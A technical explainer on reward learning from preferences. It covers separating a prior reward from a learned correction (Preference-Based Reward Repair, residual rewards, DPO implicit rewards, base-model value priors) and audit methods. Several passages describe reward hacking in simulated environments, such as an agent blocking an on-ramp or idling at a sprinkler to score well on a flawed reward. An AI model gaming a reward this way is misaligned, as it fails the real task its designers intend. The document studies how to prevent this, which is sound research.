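Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues choose more deliberately among equally good corrections. In the traffic example, a prior that rewards speed gives blocking the on-ramp a return of 8 and letting cars merge a return of 5. People prefer merging 88% of the time, so with κ = 1, merging's total return must be 2 points higher than blocking's. The correction must therefore favour merging by 5 points, 3 to offset the prior's preference for blocking and 2 to give merging the required lead.

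Suppose a third option, slowing slightly to open gaps, has a prior return of 6. Nobody has compared it with any other option, and its correction is zero.

| Approach | Correction to merging | Correction to blocking | Total for merging | Total for blocking | Best option for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the winner | +5 | 0 | 10 | 8 | Merging |
| Do half of each | +2.5 | −2.5 | 7.5 | 5.5 | Merging |
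| Lower the loser | 0 | −5 | 5 | 3 | Opening gaps |

All three rows predict the 88% exactly. An ordinary squared penalty on both corrections would select the middle row. Preference-Based Reward Repair selects the last one, using a loss with three terms:

loss = preference loss
+ λ₁ × average of [g(A)² + g(B)²] over pairs the prior ranked correctly
+ λ₂ × average of g(winner)² over pairs the prior ranked wrongly

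Here g(A) is the discounted sum of the corrections along trajectory A. The original prior determines each pair's group, so pairs don't change groups as g is trained.

The first penalty discourages changes where the prior already ranks the pair the same way as the label. The second applies only to the winner, so it does not penalize lowering the loser's reward. In the traffic example, the second penalty, before multiplying by λ₂, is 25 for raising the winner, 6.25 for splitting the change equally between the two, and 0 for lowering the loser.

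This choice makes sense if the prior is over-optimistic, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues define as r0 being at least as high as the true reward for every transition. They argue that over-optimistic rewards account for most known examples of reward hacking, where an agent scores well on a flawed reward while failing at the real task. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) also links reward hacking to optimism, but its definition requires only that the flawed reward be far above the true one for at least one state and action.

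Preferences between these two trajectories can't confirm the assumption. Suppose the prior's score for blocking was correct, but its score for merging was too low and should have been 10. People would still choose merging 88% of the time, and the method would still subtract 5 points from blocking's score.

The first penalty also relies on the assumption that rewards are correct if they give the correct ranking. In the earlier gamble example, the prior ranked every outcome correctly but set the reward for winning too low, so this penalty would discourage the necessary correction.

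Together, the penalties fix the additive constant, which preferences leave open, because adding the same amount to every trajectory would generally increase the penalties. But they act only on the sum over a trajectory, so they don't determine how to divide it among steps. The delivery robot's correction of +4 for pick-ups and −4 for deliveries is only shaping, but it would incur no penalty on completed deliveries (ignoring discounting) because the two cancel.

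### What happens when the penalties fade?

In the experiments, λ₁ and λ₂ both equalled 10 divided by the number of pairs the prior had ranked correctly. Both shrink as that number grows, which allows the preferences to override the assumptions as evidence accumulates.

However, if two corrections have exactly the same preference loss, even a tiny, fading penalty determines which one is chosen. More comparisons of merging and blocking would reduce λ₂, but lowering the loser's reward would still incur the smallest penalty.

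In practice, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reinitialize the correction network in each round and train it for 50 or 200 passes through the data. With a very weak penalty, training could stop before the penalty had much effect, so the learned correction would depend partly on the starting weights.

### Do the penalties help?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method in four simulated environments, each with a prior known to cause reward hacking.

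| Task | Flaw in the prior | Resulting behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic policy | Ignores the political cost of lockdowns | Keeps strict lockdowns when infections are low |
| Insulin dosing | Puts financial cost first | Sacrifices the patient's health |
| Highway traffic | Rewards mean speed | Blocks the on-ramp |
| Watering tomatoes in a grid | Treats tomatoes as watered when the agent stands at a sprinkler | Goes to the sprinkler and stays there |

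In each round, the method trains an agent on the current total reward, compares its trajectories with those of a reference policy, and refits the correction to all the preferences collected so far. The reference policies were trained to imitate human strategies or rule-based controllers, or were trained on an easier version of the task. Simulated people labeled the comparisons, choosing according to a Bradley-Terry model with the true reward. Each round used 361 comparisons for traffic and tomatoes, 1,521 for insulin and 6,241 for the pandemic.

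The baselines included learning a reward from scratch, staying close to the reference policy, and the method of Cao and colleagues. Preference-Based Reward Repair matched or beat all of them in every environment. With nine seeds, it was significantly better than each baseline in at least one round in every environment except the traffic task, and no baseline significantly outperformed it once it had preference data.

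The Residual Reward Model did badly on the tomato task. Its agent passed three tomatoes on the way to the sprinkler, so the correction learned to reward those three from comparisons among the agent's own trajectories. The next agent took much the same route and never reached the other tomatoes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the method worked for robots because the priors used there led toward the goal.

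That wouldn't explain why the reversed prior, which led away from it, succeeded. The reversed prior may have succeeded because distances change smoothly, so many pairs of clips show that the prior has the wrong sign. Comparing trips to the sprinkler gives no information about tomatoes elsewhere.

The researchers tested the effect of the penalties by removing both and keeping everything else the same. Results became less stable, and returns fell in all four environments. In the tomato task, for example, the reference policy watered three tomatoes and usually won its comparisons. Without penalties, training raised the reward for whatever the reference policy did, so the agent copied it and ignored the remaining tomatoes. The same thing happened in the first row of the traffic example, where raising the winner's reward kept the agent from trying the third option.

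Adding the penalties to the Residual Reward Model matched the full method only in the traffic environment. The comparisons with the reference policy also contributed to the full method's performance.

Removing one penalty at a time did no harm in the traffic and tomato tasks. The penalty on correctly ranked pairs mattered more in the pandemic task, and the penalty on winners mattered more in the insulin task.

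The penalty assumes that the prior is over-optimistic, yet it helped most in the insulin environment, where the prior undervalues good treatment because that treatment costs money. Good performance therefore doesn't validate the assumption behind the penalty.

### When the prior is too pessimistic

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also built priors meant to violate the assumption. In the tomato task, they made the prior penalize visits to three of the nine tomatoes. The method still came close to the best possible return, but it needed more preferences. In the traffic task, they removed the reward for vehicle speed from an otherwise correct formula, and one round of comparisons repaired it.

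Their pandemic test reduced the penalty for critical cases to a twentieth of its true size. Reducing a penalty can only raise the reward, so this prior is over-optimistic by their own definition, and the test provides little evidence about pessimism.

A prior with no information was much harder to repair. When the researchers used a randomly initialised neural network as the prior in the tomato task, the method didn't recover near-optimal performance. They recommend learning from scratch in such cases.

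### What the theorems guarantee

The first group of theorems assumes that each trajectory's return is a weighted sum of known features and that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model. The theorems also require the method to explore uncertain options when comparisons with the reference policy would provide too little information. Then the method's total shortfall in return over T rounds grows roughly in proportion to √T, so the average shortfall per round shrinks toward zero. The main experiments didn't use this extra exploration, so the theorems don't cover them.

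Another theorem covers the simpler exploration used in the experiments. It assumes error-free choices based on regret, comparisons of every possible trajectory from the two policies, penalties that shrink to zero, and a total reward that agrees with every label. Under these assumptions, if the agent's policy stays the same from one round to the next, it performs at least as well as the reference policy.

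The theorem holds because the agent's policy is optimal for the total reward. Its trajectories therefore have no regret under that reward, and the reference policy's trajectories can't do better. Since the total reward agrees with the labels, the same ranking holds under the true reward. The simulated people in the experiments made noisy choices based on returns, so even this theorem doesn't fully describe the experiments.

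A policy that only matches the reference policy can also be far from optimal. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give an example in which the agent finds an option that beats the reference policy. The prior ranked the two correctly, so the first penalty discourages further changes. The agent never tries the best option, which the prior ranked lower.

None of these theorems says that g converges to the true reward minus the prior. They concern only how well the agent behaves.

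### A residual that isn't a remainder

In CoRe, by Ni and colleagues, a language model rewrites the formula. The method restricts the formula and the residual to values between −0.5 and 0.5 and then adds them. But the residual's preference loss, as written, contains only the residual network, so the residual would learn to predict the labels by itself even if the formula already predicted them all perfectly.

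The residual is therefore a second complete reward, trained on the same kind of labels that help select the formula. In this system, a vision-language model produces the labels from videos. Subtracting the formula from the total would recover the residual, apart from the limits, but the residual is not a record of what the formula missed.

The results fit this reading. On a soccer task, the formula and the residual each reached 100% success alone. On harder tasks, they complemented each other. For hammering a nail, the formula alone reached 54%, the residual alone 49%, and their sum 98%.

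Ni and colleagues address one ambiguity that the other two methods leave open, which is how to divide a clip's reward among its steps. The vision-language model rates each frame's importance, and a second loss term pushes the residual's rewards toward the same pattern. This raised the residual's own success at hammering from 13% to 49%. But the ratings had an average correlation of only 0.48 with actual progress, so they are only a useful guess about where the reward belongs.

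### Neither method checks its correction

The two methods with a frozen prior would treat the traffic example differently. Preference-Based Reward Repair would lower the return for blocking. A Residual Reward Model might raise the return for merging, lower it for blocking, or do both, depending on its network and training. Both choices are conventions, and the comparison between merging and blocking gives no reason to prefer one convention over the other.

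The researchers knew the true reward in their simulations, so they could have tested the correction g by comparing it with the true reward minus the prior, after allowing for scale, constants and shaping. Cao and colleagues instead measured success, return and agreement with the labels, while Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues measured the return of the trained agents. Those are sensible tests of a training method, but a method can do well on them even if the correction it learned is wrong.

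The insulin task suggests that this can happen. New agents trained on the repaired reward for the usual number of steps learned a near-optimal policy. When they trained for much longer, their performance got worse, so the reward probably still mis-scored behaviour that the shorter training hadn't reached.

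## Can the correction be separated when the prior is a pretrained language model?

Reward-repair methods keep the correction in a separate network, but training a chatbot on preferences changes the same weights that hold the prior. The correction still has an exact formula if the preferences train the chatbot directly, with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, but not if they train a reward model that starts from a language model's weights.

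### Deriving the correction

For a given prompt x, the developer wants a policy π that maximises

average of g(x, y) − β × average of log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

Both averages are over responses y drawn from π. The second average is the KL divergence from the reference policy, which is zero if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. To find the best policy, define

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(g(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

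where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this for g and substituting the result into the objective turns it into

β log Z(x) − β × (KL divergence of π from π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is largest when π = π*, so π* is the best policy. Taking logarithms gives β log π* = β log π_ref + g − β log Z(x). As before, this is the sum of the prior, the correction, and a term that depends only on the prompt.

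For example, suppose the reference policy writes response A 80% of the time and response B 20% of the time, and people prefer B in 73% of comparisons. With κ = 1, the reward for B is then one point higher than the reward for A.

| β | How often the trained policy writes A |
|---|---|
| 2 | 71% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 35% |
| 0.1 | 0.02% |

The correction is the same in every row. Only its weight relative to the prior changes.

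### The implicit reward

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used this formula to avoid training a separate reward model. Their method, DPO, puts the implicit reward

β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

into the Bradley-Terry formula as the score of response y, and adjusts π until the scores match people's choices. This score differs from g by β log Z(x), which is the same for every response to a prompt and therefore cancels in comparisons.

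A residual reward puts r0 + g into the Bradley-Terry formula, whereas DPO puts in only g, so the correction alone must account for people's choices. If the reference policy already wrote B 73% of the time, DPO with β = 1 would still give B a one-point lead, and the trained policy would write B 88% of the time.

That makes the correction easier to interpret, because a wrong value of κ only rescales g, whereas with a residual reward it mixes some of the prior into g. If people's true κ is 2, B's real lead is half a point, and the implicit reward doubles it without mixing in any of the reference policy.

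An auditor needs the right reference policy, though. Comparing the trained model with some other model would add the difference between the two references to the result.

Like any reward learned from comparisons, the implicit reward has an arbitrary zero point for each prompt. Rafailov and colleagues prove that shifting this zero point doesn't change the best policy and that, under mild assumptions, the implicit reward can represent any reward up to such a shift. In the example with β = 1, the implicit rewards are −0.30 for A and +0.70 for B, but only the one-point difference between them is meaningful.

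Treating an implicit reward of zero as neutral can be misleading. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) shows that the implicit reward, averaged over the reference policy's own responses, can never be positive. Developers often train the reference policy on the preferred responses first. The average implicit reward of those responses must then fall during DPO, even though people chose them.

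### Dividing the correction among tokens

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the implicit reward of a response is a sum over its tokens. *From r to Q* treats the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. Each token's share is then

β log [π(token) / π_ref(token)] = r(token) + V(text after the token) − V(text before it)

where V is the best expected future reward from that point, after the KL penalty. This is potential-based shaping without discounting, so the preferences and the reference policy can fix each token's log-ratio without fixing the token rewards behind it.

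The log-ratios can still be informative. In one example, a Reddit user had been offered an entry-level job with a salary of 38,000. The researchers changed a summary of the post to say 250,000 and "management position", and a DPO-trained model gave those wrong tokens noticeably lower scores. They present this as a qualitative example, not a systematic test.

The correction is portable in the practical sense that the same log-ratios can be applied to a different language model, by multiplying that model's token probabilities by π/π_ref (raised to a chosen power) and rescaling the results to sum to 1.

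### What if the model can't express the right correction?

The derivation allows π to be any probability distribution over responses. But a real network has far fewer weights than there are possible responses, so raising the probability of one response also changes the probabilities of others. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) proves that DPO finds the implicit reward closest to the true reward among those the model can express, with closeness depending on how often each pair appears in the data. If the model can express the true reward, DPO finds the same policy as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older method that trains a reward model first.

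Their counterexample has three responses with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The model has one adjustable number, θ, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. Raising the first response's probability therefore always lowers the second's. The model starts at θ = 0, so all three responses are equally likely at first.

| Comparisons | Implicit reward of responses 1, 2, 3 (third set to zero) |
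|---|---|
| True reward, for reference | 1, 2, 0 |
| Almost all between 1 and 3 | 1, −1, 0 |
| All three pairs equally common | −0.43, 0.43, 0 |

If nearly all comparisons are between responses 1 and 3, training makes the best response less likely, and the average true reward falls. This happens even with unlimited data that follow the Bradley-Terry model perfectly. If all pairs are equally common, the same formula ranks the best response first but wrongly puts response 1 below response 3. The correction depends on what people compared, as it did when we projected out the prior.

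A one-parameter model is an extreme case, and the analysis is most accurate when β is large. It's less clear how much this matters for a network with billions of weights. But Gopalan and colleagues found that adding variables to DPO's loss, to make up for what the model can't express, made real language models agree better with held-out preferences.

### What if the reference policy disagrees with people?

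In the first example, the trained policy with β = 1 still wrote A 60% of the time, although people preferred B. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that cases like this break the link between the two methods. According to their theorem, DPO and RLHF pursue the same objective only if every pair satisfies

log [π_ref(winner) / π_ref(loser)] > −[r(winner) − r(loser)] / β

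In the example, the left side is −1.39 and the right side is −1, so the condition fails. It also failed for 45.5% of the pairs in a test of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with β = 0.1. The reward moved the log-odds by only 0.20 on average, whereas the reference policy's log-odds had a standard deviation of 46.69.

However, the split itself doesn't need this condition. Yang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the substitution behind DPO is valid whichever response the best policy prefers. Gopalan and colleagues' result doesn't include the condition either.

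The disagreement seems to come from the labels. If the data contain the true frequencies, with B winning 73% of the time, DPO's loss is lowest when B leads by exactly one point. That is also the RLHF solution. If each pair has only one label, the loss keeps falling as the winner's lead grows, so DPO has no finite solution, while RLHF with the true reward does. But this happens even if the reference policy ranks the pair correctly. (A separately trained reward model would have the same trouble with such labels.)

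The reference policy's ranking affects what the finished model does. In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) trained two 7-billion-parameter models on about 64,000 pairs, then checked how often the implicit reward and the model's own probabilities each favoured the better response in held-out pairs.

| β | Mistral: implicit reward | Mistral: probabilities | Tulu 2: implicit reward | Tulu 2: probabilities |
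|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.0% | 43.5% | 50.0% | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 71.8% | 49.5% | 77.3% | 46.2% |
| 0.01 | 75.1% | 60.5% | 75.8% | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 76.6% | 70.4% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

At β = 0.1, the correction matched most of the preferences, but the models' own probabilities matched them no better than chance. Lowering β gave the correction more influence, but at 0.005 the Tulu model's output degenerated.

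These results don't necessarily mean that the reference policies had bad values. A language model's log-probability measures how likely an exact wording is and falls with every added token, so a long, excellent answer can easily be less probable than a short, poor one. The reference policy's log-probabilities work as a prior in the algebra, but it's strange to interpret them as a reward.

### When the prior is only in the starting weights

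An ordinary reward model computes its scores with a new final layer added to the language model. The scores are meaningless before that layer is trained, so the starting network provides no r0 to subtract.

The prior still affects the result because the network starts with representations of words and ideas that influence how it generalises from the compared responses to others. With real datasets, this effect can be large. If people compared every possible response and the network could fit any reward, its starting weights would affect only the usual constants.

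Christian and colleagues studied this using ten public reward models from the RewardBench leaderboard, six based on Meta's Llama 3 models and four on Google's Gemma 2. In earlier work, some of the same researchers scored every token in a model's vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One Gemma-based model scored variations of "Love" highest, while a Llama-based model from the same developer, trained on the same preferences, favoured "Freedom".

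They measured such differences with lists of words that psychologists had sorted by value. Agency words concern individual goals (such as "success" and "skills"), and communion words concern relationships (such as "love" and "friends"). The reward models ranked these words as answers to 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst.

When asked about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed for the worst thing. The effects were medium-sized (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). Llama-based models still had more communion words than agency words in their top ten answers, with averages of 3.67 and 2.33, compared with 5 and 0 for Gemma-based models.

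The models also differed on a second word list, which covered moral values. For the positive questions, Llama-based models favoured authority and fairness, while Gemma-based models favoured care, loyalty and sanctity. The results for the negative questions were less consistent, because the differences in authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction instead of reversing.

### Tracing the difference to pretraining

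Christian and colleagues found the same split between agency and communion in the word probabilities of the underlying language models, both before and after instruction tuning.

They also calculated the implicit reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. Raw log-ratios gave extreme scores to junk tokens that neither model would ever write, so the researchers multiplied each log-ratio by the token's average probability under the two models. To check this score, they trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words related to authority, and the score recovered those words.

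In the comparison of Llama and Gemma, "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" for all 21 pairings of model sizes, and the gap generally grew with size. The weighted score is useful for finding noticeable differences, but it's no longer strictly a reward, because adding a constant to every log-ratio for a prompt should change nothing but can change which token ranks first after weighting.

Their notation can also cause confusion because it uses β in two ways. In their formula for the trained policy, which contains exp(β · r), β is the inverse of DPO's β, so a larger value means a weaker penalty. In their formula for the implicit reward, β has the same meaning as in DPO. The inconsistency doesn't affect their rankings, because multiplying the scores by a positive number doesn't change their order.

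### Training on identical preferences

The public reward models differed in more than their base models, so Christian and colleagues trained their own. They started from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and used the same comparisons and training settings for both. The comparisons came from Skywork, which had about 77,000 pairs, and from subsets of Unified Feedback with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs.

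With Skywork, the gap between the two models narrowed over the first 4,000 of about 9,600 training steps and then stayed roughly constant. The choice of dataset made little difference, but more data helped.

| Base models | Preference pairs | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and Gemma | 77,000 (Skywork) | Narrower, but still present |
| Llama and Gemma | 106,000 (Unified Feedback) | Mitigated |
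| Qwen and either of the others | 106,000 (Unified Feedback) | Still present |
| Llama and Gemma, with regularisation | More than 630,000 (mixed sources) | Large |

The researchers conclude that reducing the gap between Llama and Gemma took roughly 100,000 pairs. Training made two passes over each dataset, so larger datasets also meant more training steps. But the Skywork gap had stopped narrowing well before training ended, so extra steps alone probably wouldn't have closed it.

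Qwen, a model from Alibaba, favoured communion even more strongly than Gemma did. Its gap didn't narrow on Skywork and may have widened.

Another team trained the two public models in the last row. Its method kept the language model's original output layer and added a penalty to preserve the model's ability to generate text. This could also have preserved the base model's values, so the result doesn't show that 630,000 ordinary comparisons would leave a large gap.

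Between the first saved checkpoint and the last, the Gemma-based model raised agency words such as "choice" and lowered communion words such as "neighbors". The Llama-based model raised "marriages" and "families" and lowered "accuracy". If we define the correction as the change during training, the same labels produced a correction towards agency in one model and towards communion in the other. The change depends on where training starts, as it did with the sensible and reversed robot priors.

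### How far does the evidence go?

Christian and colleagues tracked only two dimensions of value during training, and they note that removing differences across many dimensions might take more data. Their controlled experiments used small models, mainly from two families, and they describe the Qwen results as exploratory. They tested mostly one-word answers, though earlier work found similar patterns in longer ones. Comparing models that divide text into different tokens also requires care.

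The training used low-rank adaptation, which adds small trainable matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. This may be another limitation, because training every weight might have overwritten more of the prior.

The study appeared at ICLR in 2026, and there seems to have been no direct replication or published reply by December. Some related work has similar findings. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studied language models, not reward models. It found that values shifted greatly early in training, and that the choice of base model and pretraining data had more persistent effects than the choice of feedback dataset or alignment method.

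In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested public reward models that shared a training pipeline but had different base models. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question the reward model could otherwise get right, the version based on Llama 8B favoured the wrong answer 31% of the time, compared with 24% for the version based on Qwen 8B. This suggests that the base model affects more than the ranking of value words, though the study didn't trace the difference to pretraining.

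*Value Drifts* (2025) offers a partial explanation for why such effects persist. It found that preference training on widely used datasets hardly changed the values that language models had acquired from earlier fine-tuning. In those datasets, the preferred and rejected responses expressed similar values, so the comparisons contained little information about which values people wanted. Preference training could override the earlier values when it used synthetic datasets with a wider gap between the values in the two responses. A prior in the starting weights may therefore persist through 100,000 comparisons because few of them are relevant to it.

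## How can one check what the preference data contributed?

If a bias from pretraining can survive 100,000 comparisons, a developer can't assume that a trained reward reflects what people chose. A good fit doesn't show that it does, because changes in the prior and the correction can offset each other and leave the fit the same. The easiest check needs only the finished reward and the data. Stronger checks need a second training run, new comparisons, or an outside measurement of the choice sensitivity κ.

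### Quantities that every fit agrees on

A statement such as "the correction to A is +0.5" depends on an arbitrary constant and on κ. Taking differences between responses to the same prompt removes the constant. An auditor can also remove the dependence on κ by looking for combinations of responses in which the prior rewards cancel. In the running example, responses A, B and C had prior rewards of 2, 1 and 0, which cancel because 2 − 2(1) + 0 = 0. The same combination of corrections, κ[g(A) − 2g(B) + g(C)], was −1.5 for every κ.

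Suppose a fourth response, D, has a prior reward of 1, the same as B, and people prefer B to D 82% of the time. Then κ[g(B) − g(D)] is 1.5. The correction might favour B over D by 1.5 points (if κ = 1) or by 0.75 (if κ = 2). But the two combinations are equal in size whatever κ is, so an auditor can safely report that they are equal.

Pooling prompts can produce misleading numbers, because each prompt has its own constant. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) retested a published method for removing a reward's correlation with response length. Across five reward models, the method cut the average size of the pooled correlation from 0.316 to 0.037 on one benchmark. But within prompts, four of the models came to favour shorter responses, and in three of those the correlation was stronger than the original.

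Any report on a correction should also state the comparison distribution and the κ that the developer assumed. When we projected out the prior, changing the mix of pairs changed the correction, even though people's values stayed the same.

### Swapping the prior

To check where a response's reward came from when the response was not in any comparison, a developer can replace the prior with a different one, retrain the correction on the same labels, and compare the two total rewards.

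In the table, people have compared A, B and C as before, but nobody has compared response E with anything. The developer sets κ to 1 and uses a very weak squared penalty on the correction. All values are relative to C.

| Response | First prior | Total | Second prior | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 3 | 3.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

The totals for A, B and C agree because the labels determine them. The prior decides whether E is the best response or only the third best. (E gains half a point over its prior in both runs because the penalty leaves C with a correction of −0.5.)

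Comparing the corrections instead would be a mistake. Relative to C, the correction to A is 0.5 in the first run and 1.5 in the second, and both are right. When the totals agree, the corrections must differ by exactly as much as the priors do, as happened when Cao and colleagues reversed a robot's prior.

The same reasoning applies to simulators when engineers can run an accurate model only a few times. According to *Hyper-differential sensitivity analysis with respect to model discrepancy* (2026), the prior then matters most in the directions that the data contain little information about.

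Agreement between the totals is weaker evidence than disagreement, because two priors may share a mistake, or two networks with the same architecture may extrapolate in the same way. Choosing very different priors helps, as does running each with several random seeds to see how much the totals vary when the prior stays the same. Shuffling the labels is a further control, because if the totals for E still agree, the labels didn't cause the agreement.

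The swap also can't detect a wrong κ. With κ set to 2, the totals for A, B and C would all be half as large, but the two runs would still agree. So the test shows whether the data determined the total reward, not how to divide it.

For reward models that start from a language model, swapping the prior means swapping the base model, as Christian and colleagues did with Llama and Gemma.

### Comparing options that the prior scores equally

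New comparisons can isolate the correction more directly. If the prior gives A and B the same reward, the log-odds of choosing A over B are

κ · [g(A) − g(B)]

The majority choice then gives the sign of the difference in g, even if κ is unknown. Rescaling the prior during training does not change this, because the two prior rewards stay equal.

If the prior has several adjustable weights, the options need to match on every feature in the formula. In the three-trip example, the engineer couldn't tell whether people disliked speed or only crashes. Suppose we add another trip at speed 3 that ends safely, and people choose it over the crashed trip 95% of the time. With κ = 1, the correction favours the safe trip by about 3 points, whatever weight the formula gives speed.

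Exact ties may be rare, but near ties are good enough. With κ = 1, a gap of 0.1 in prior reward would only shift an even split to 52.5%.

Comparisons between options with equal prior reward can't be used to detect any part of the correction g that depends only on the prior reward r0, because that part has the same value for both options. For example, if people wanted the exact opposite of the prior, the correction would be −2r0, and every equal-prior comparison would split evenly. An auditor who looked only at these comparisons would wrongly conclude that people had nothing to add. The dataset therefore also needs pairs with different prior rewards.

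*Robust Experimental Designs for Model Calibration* (2020) divides a simulator's measurements in a similar way. It chooses some measurements to estimate the parameters, as if the simulator had no discrepancy, and others to estimate the discrepancy. This eases the identification problem but relies on the simulator being roughly right.

### Can choices between gambles reveal κ?

Choices between gambles reveal how much people value one outcome relative to others, but they can't identify κ separately from the utility function, just as ordinary comparisons can't. Chen and Liu (2026) acknowledge this in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, where they fit a utility function and a noise scale, which corresponds to 1/κ, to such choices. They fix the scale of utility by setting it to 0 for the worst outcome and 1 for the best.

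To do the same in the prior's units, a developer would have to know the true reward gap between two outcomes, so they can't determine κ from gambles alone.

Gambles make it easier to construct equal-prior comparisons. A coin flip between A and C has an expected prior reward of 1, the same as B. If people judge gambles by their expected reward, the log-odds of choosing the coin flip over B are 0.5 × 2.5 + 0.5 × 0 − 2 = −0.75, so they choose it 32% of the time. The prior contributes nothing to this number. But real choices between gambles are noisy. Chen and Liu cite evidence that people are consistent only about 75–85% of the time.

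Money could provide an outside unit. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) asked five labelers how much they would hypothetically pay to replace one chatbot response with another, covering more than 25,000 pairs. Labelers reported that each item took about 6–10% longer than an ordinary comparison.

One reason to check is that choice frequencies can be a poor guide to importance. Nearly everyone will prefer a response with an obvious spelling mistake removed, and the same is true of dangerous medical advice, so Bradley-Terry treats the two improvements as about equally large. The amounts people gave also had thinner tails than Whitfill and Slocum say Bradley-Terry implies. Training on the amounts instead of choices cut the squared error on held-out amounts by 56%, although this test favours a model trained on amounts.

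Combining the amounts people would pay with their choices would give κ per dollar. For example, if people would pay $2 for an improvement and choose it 73% of the time, κ is 0.5 per dollar. That is enough if the prior is already in dollars, like the cost of a treatment. If the prior is a distance in metres, the developer still needs an exchange rate between metres and dollars. Whitfill and Slocum also suggest dividing each labeler's amounts by their standard deviation, which makes labelers easier to compare, but the amounts are then no longer in dollars.

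The more direct option is to estimate κ in a calibration phase with a known reward, as Ghosal and colleagues did, but κ may differ between rewards. In their simulations with demonstrations, the fitted κ hardly varied between rewards when the simulated people were short-sighted. It varied more when they were too optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen, so a value fitted on one reward was less reliable for another.

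Once a developer has an outside estimate, it's better not to let the preference data change it. Gardner, Rogers and colleagues (2021), in *Learning model discrepancy*, do this with simulators by settling the parameters before learning the discrepancy, so the two can't trade off against each other. To allow for uncertainty, they draw many values from the distribution of the parameters, run the simulator with each, and combine the resulting fits. A developer could likewise draw values of κ from a calibration study and calculate g for each one.

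### Predicting the separation before collecting data

Comparisons are expensive, so it would be useful to know in advance whether they will separate the prior from the correction. Arendt, Apley and Chen (2016), in *A preposterior analysis to predict identifiability*, developed a way to predict this for simulators. Before running the physical experiment, they use the simulator to calculate how uncertain the calibration parameters will probably be afterward. In their examples, this predicted reasonably well the uncertainty they found once they had the data. An engineer can therefore compare possible experiments and run the most informative one.

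In general, one can do a preposterior analysis by simulation:

1. Draw a possible truth from the prior distributions.
2. Simulate the data that the proposed experiment would produce.
3. Fit the model and record how uncertain the parameters remain.
4. Repeat this many times and average the results.

A simple version for preferences doesn't need simulation. We treat κ as a normal variable with a standard deviation of 1, and the correction in log-odds, κg, as an independent normal variable for each response, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. We also suppose that people compare each pair so often that we know the log-odds exactly. The last two columns below give the standard deviations that remain.

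| Pair compared | Gap in prior reward | κ | Difference in κg between the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 | 1.41 |
| A and B | 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| A and C | 2 | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| B and D | 0 | 1 | 0 |

We learn the most about κ by comparing A and C, but the correction remains almost as uncertain as before. A developer who wants to interpret the correction should therefore spend more of the budget on pairs like B and D, because comparing them determines the difference in κg exactly, even though it gives no information about κ.

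The data narrow κ here only because we assumed that the corrections were centred on zero and unrelated to the prior. If the corrections tended to rise with the prior reward, the calculation would be too optimistic, and we couldn't detect the mistake from the comparisons.

The amount of computation is another obstacle. *Demonstration of the Relationship between Sensitivity and Identifiability for Inverse Uncertainty Quantification* (2018) describes an extension that predicts which additional outputs of a simulator are worth measuring, and reports that it requires a lot of computation. With a neural network, every simulated dataset would require another training run, so a developer would probably need a simpler stand-in for the network.

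Choosing data to improve predictions may not help separate the correction from the prior. In *Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design for Prediction in Physical Experiments*, Zhu and Hainy (2026) choose measurements one at a time to improve the predictions of Kennedy and O'Hagan's model. Those predictions can be accurate even when the split is wrong.

### Estimating the prior's average error

An auditor may not need the whole correction. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in *Science*, combines many machine predictions with a few human labels to estimate an average:

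estimate = average prediction on all items + average of (human label − prediction) on the labelled items

The last term is the predictor's average error. Estimating it doesn't require modelling where the errors occur, so the method works even if the error function is impossible to learn. The predictor must stay fixed, and in the basic version the labelled items must be a random sample of the items of interest.

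Suppose a prior reward scores a new chatbot higher than an old one on 70% of 10,000 prompts. People then judge a random 200 of these prompts. On this sample, the prior scores the new chatbot higher 72% of the time, but people prefer it only 64% of the time, so the prior overstates its win rate by 8 points. Subtracting 8 points from 70% gives a corrected estimate of 62%. If the prior's ranking differs from people's on 20 of the 200 prompts, the 95% interval for this estimate is about ±4 points, compared with ±7 using the human labels alone.

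This calculation measures how far people's choices depart from the prior's on average, over a stated set of prompts, without using κ or dividing the reward. It doesn't show which responses the prior got wrong, and large errors in opposite directions could cancel out.

Fresh labels can also show how much the preference data improved the reward. The auditor measures how often the prior and the total reward each pick the response that people prefer, then subtracts the prior's accuracy from the total reward's. A clear gain is good evidence that the preference data contributed something useful, though it doesn't show what g contains.

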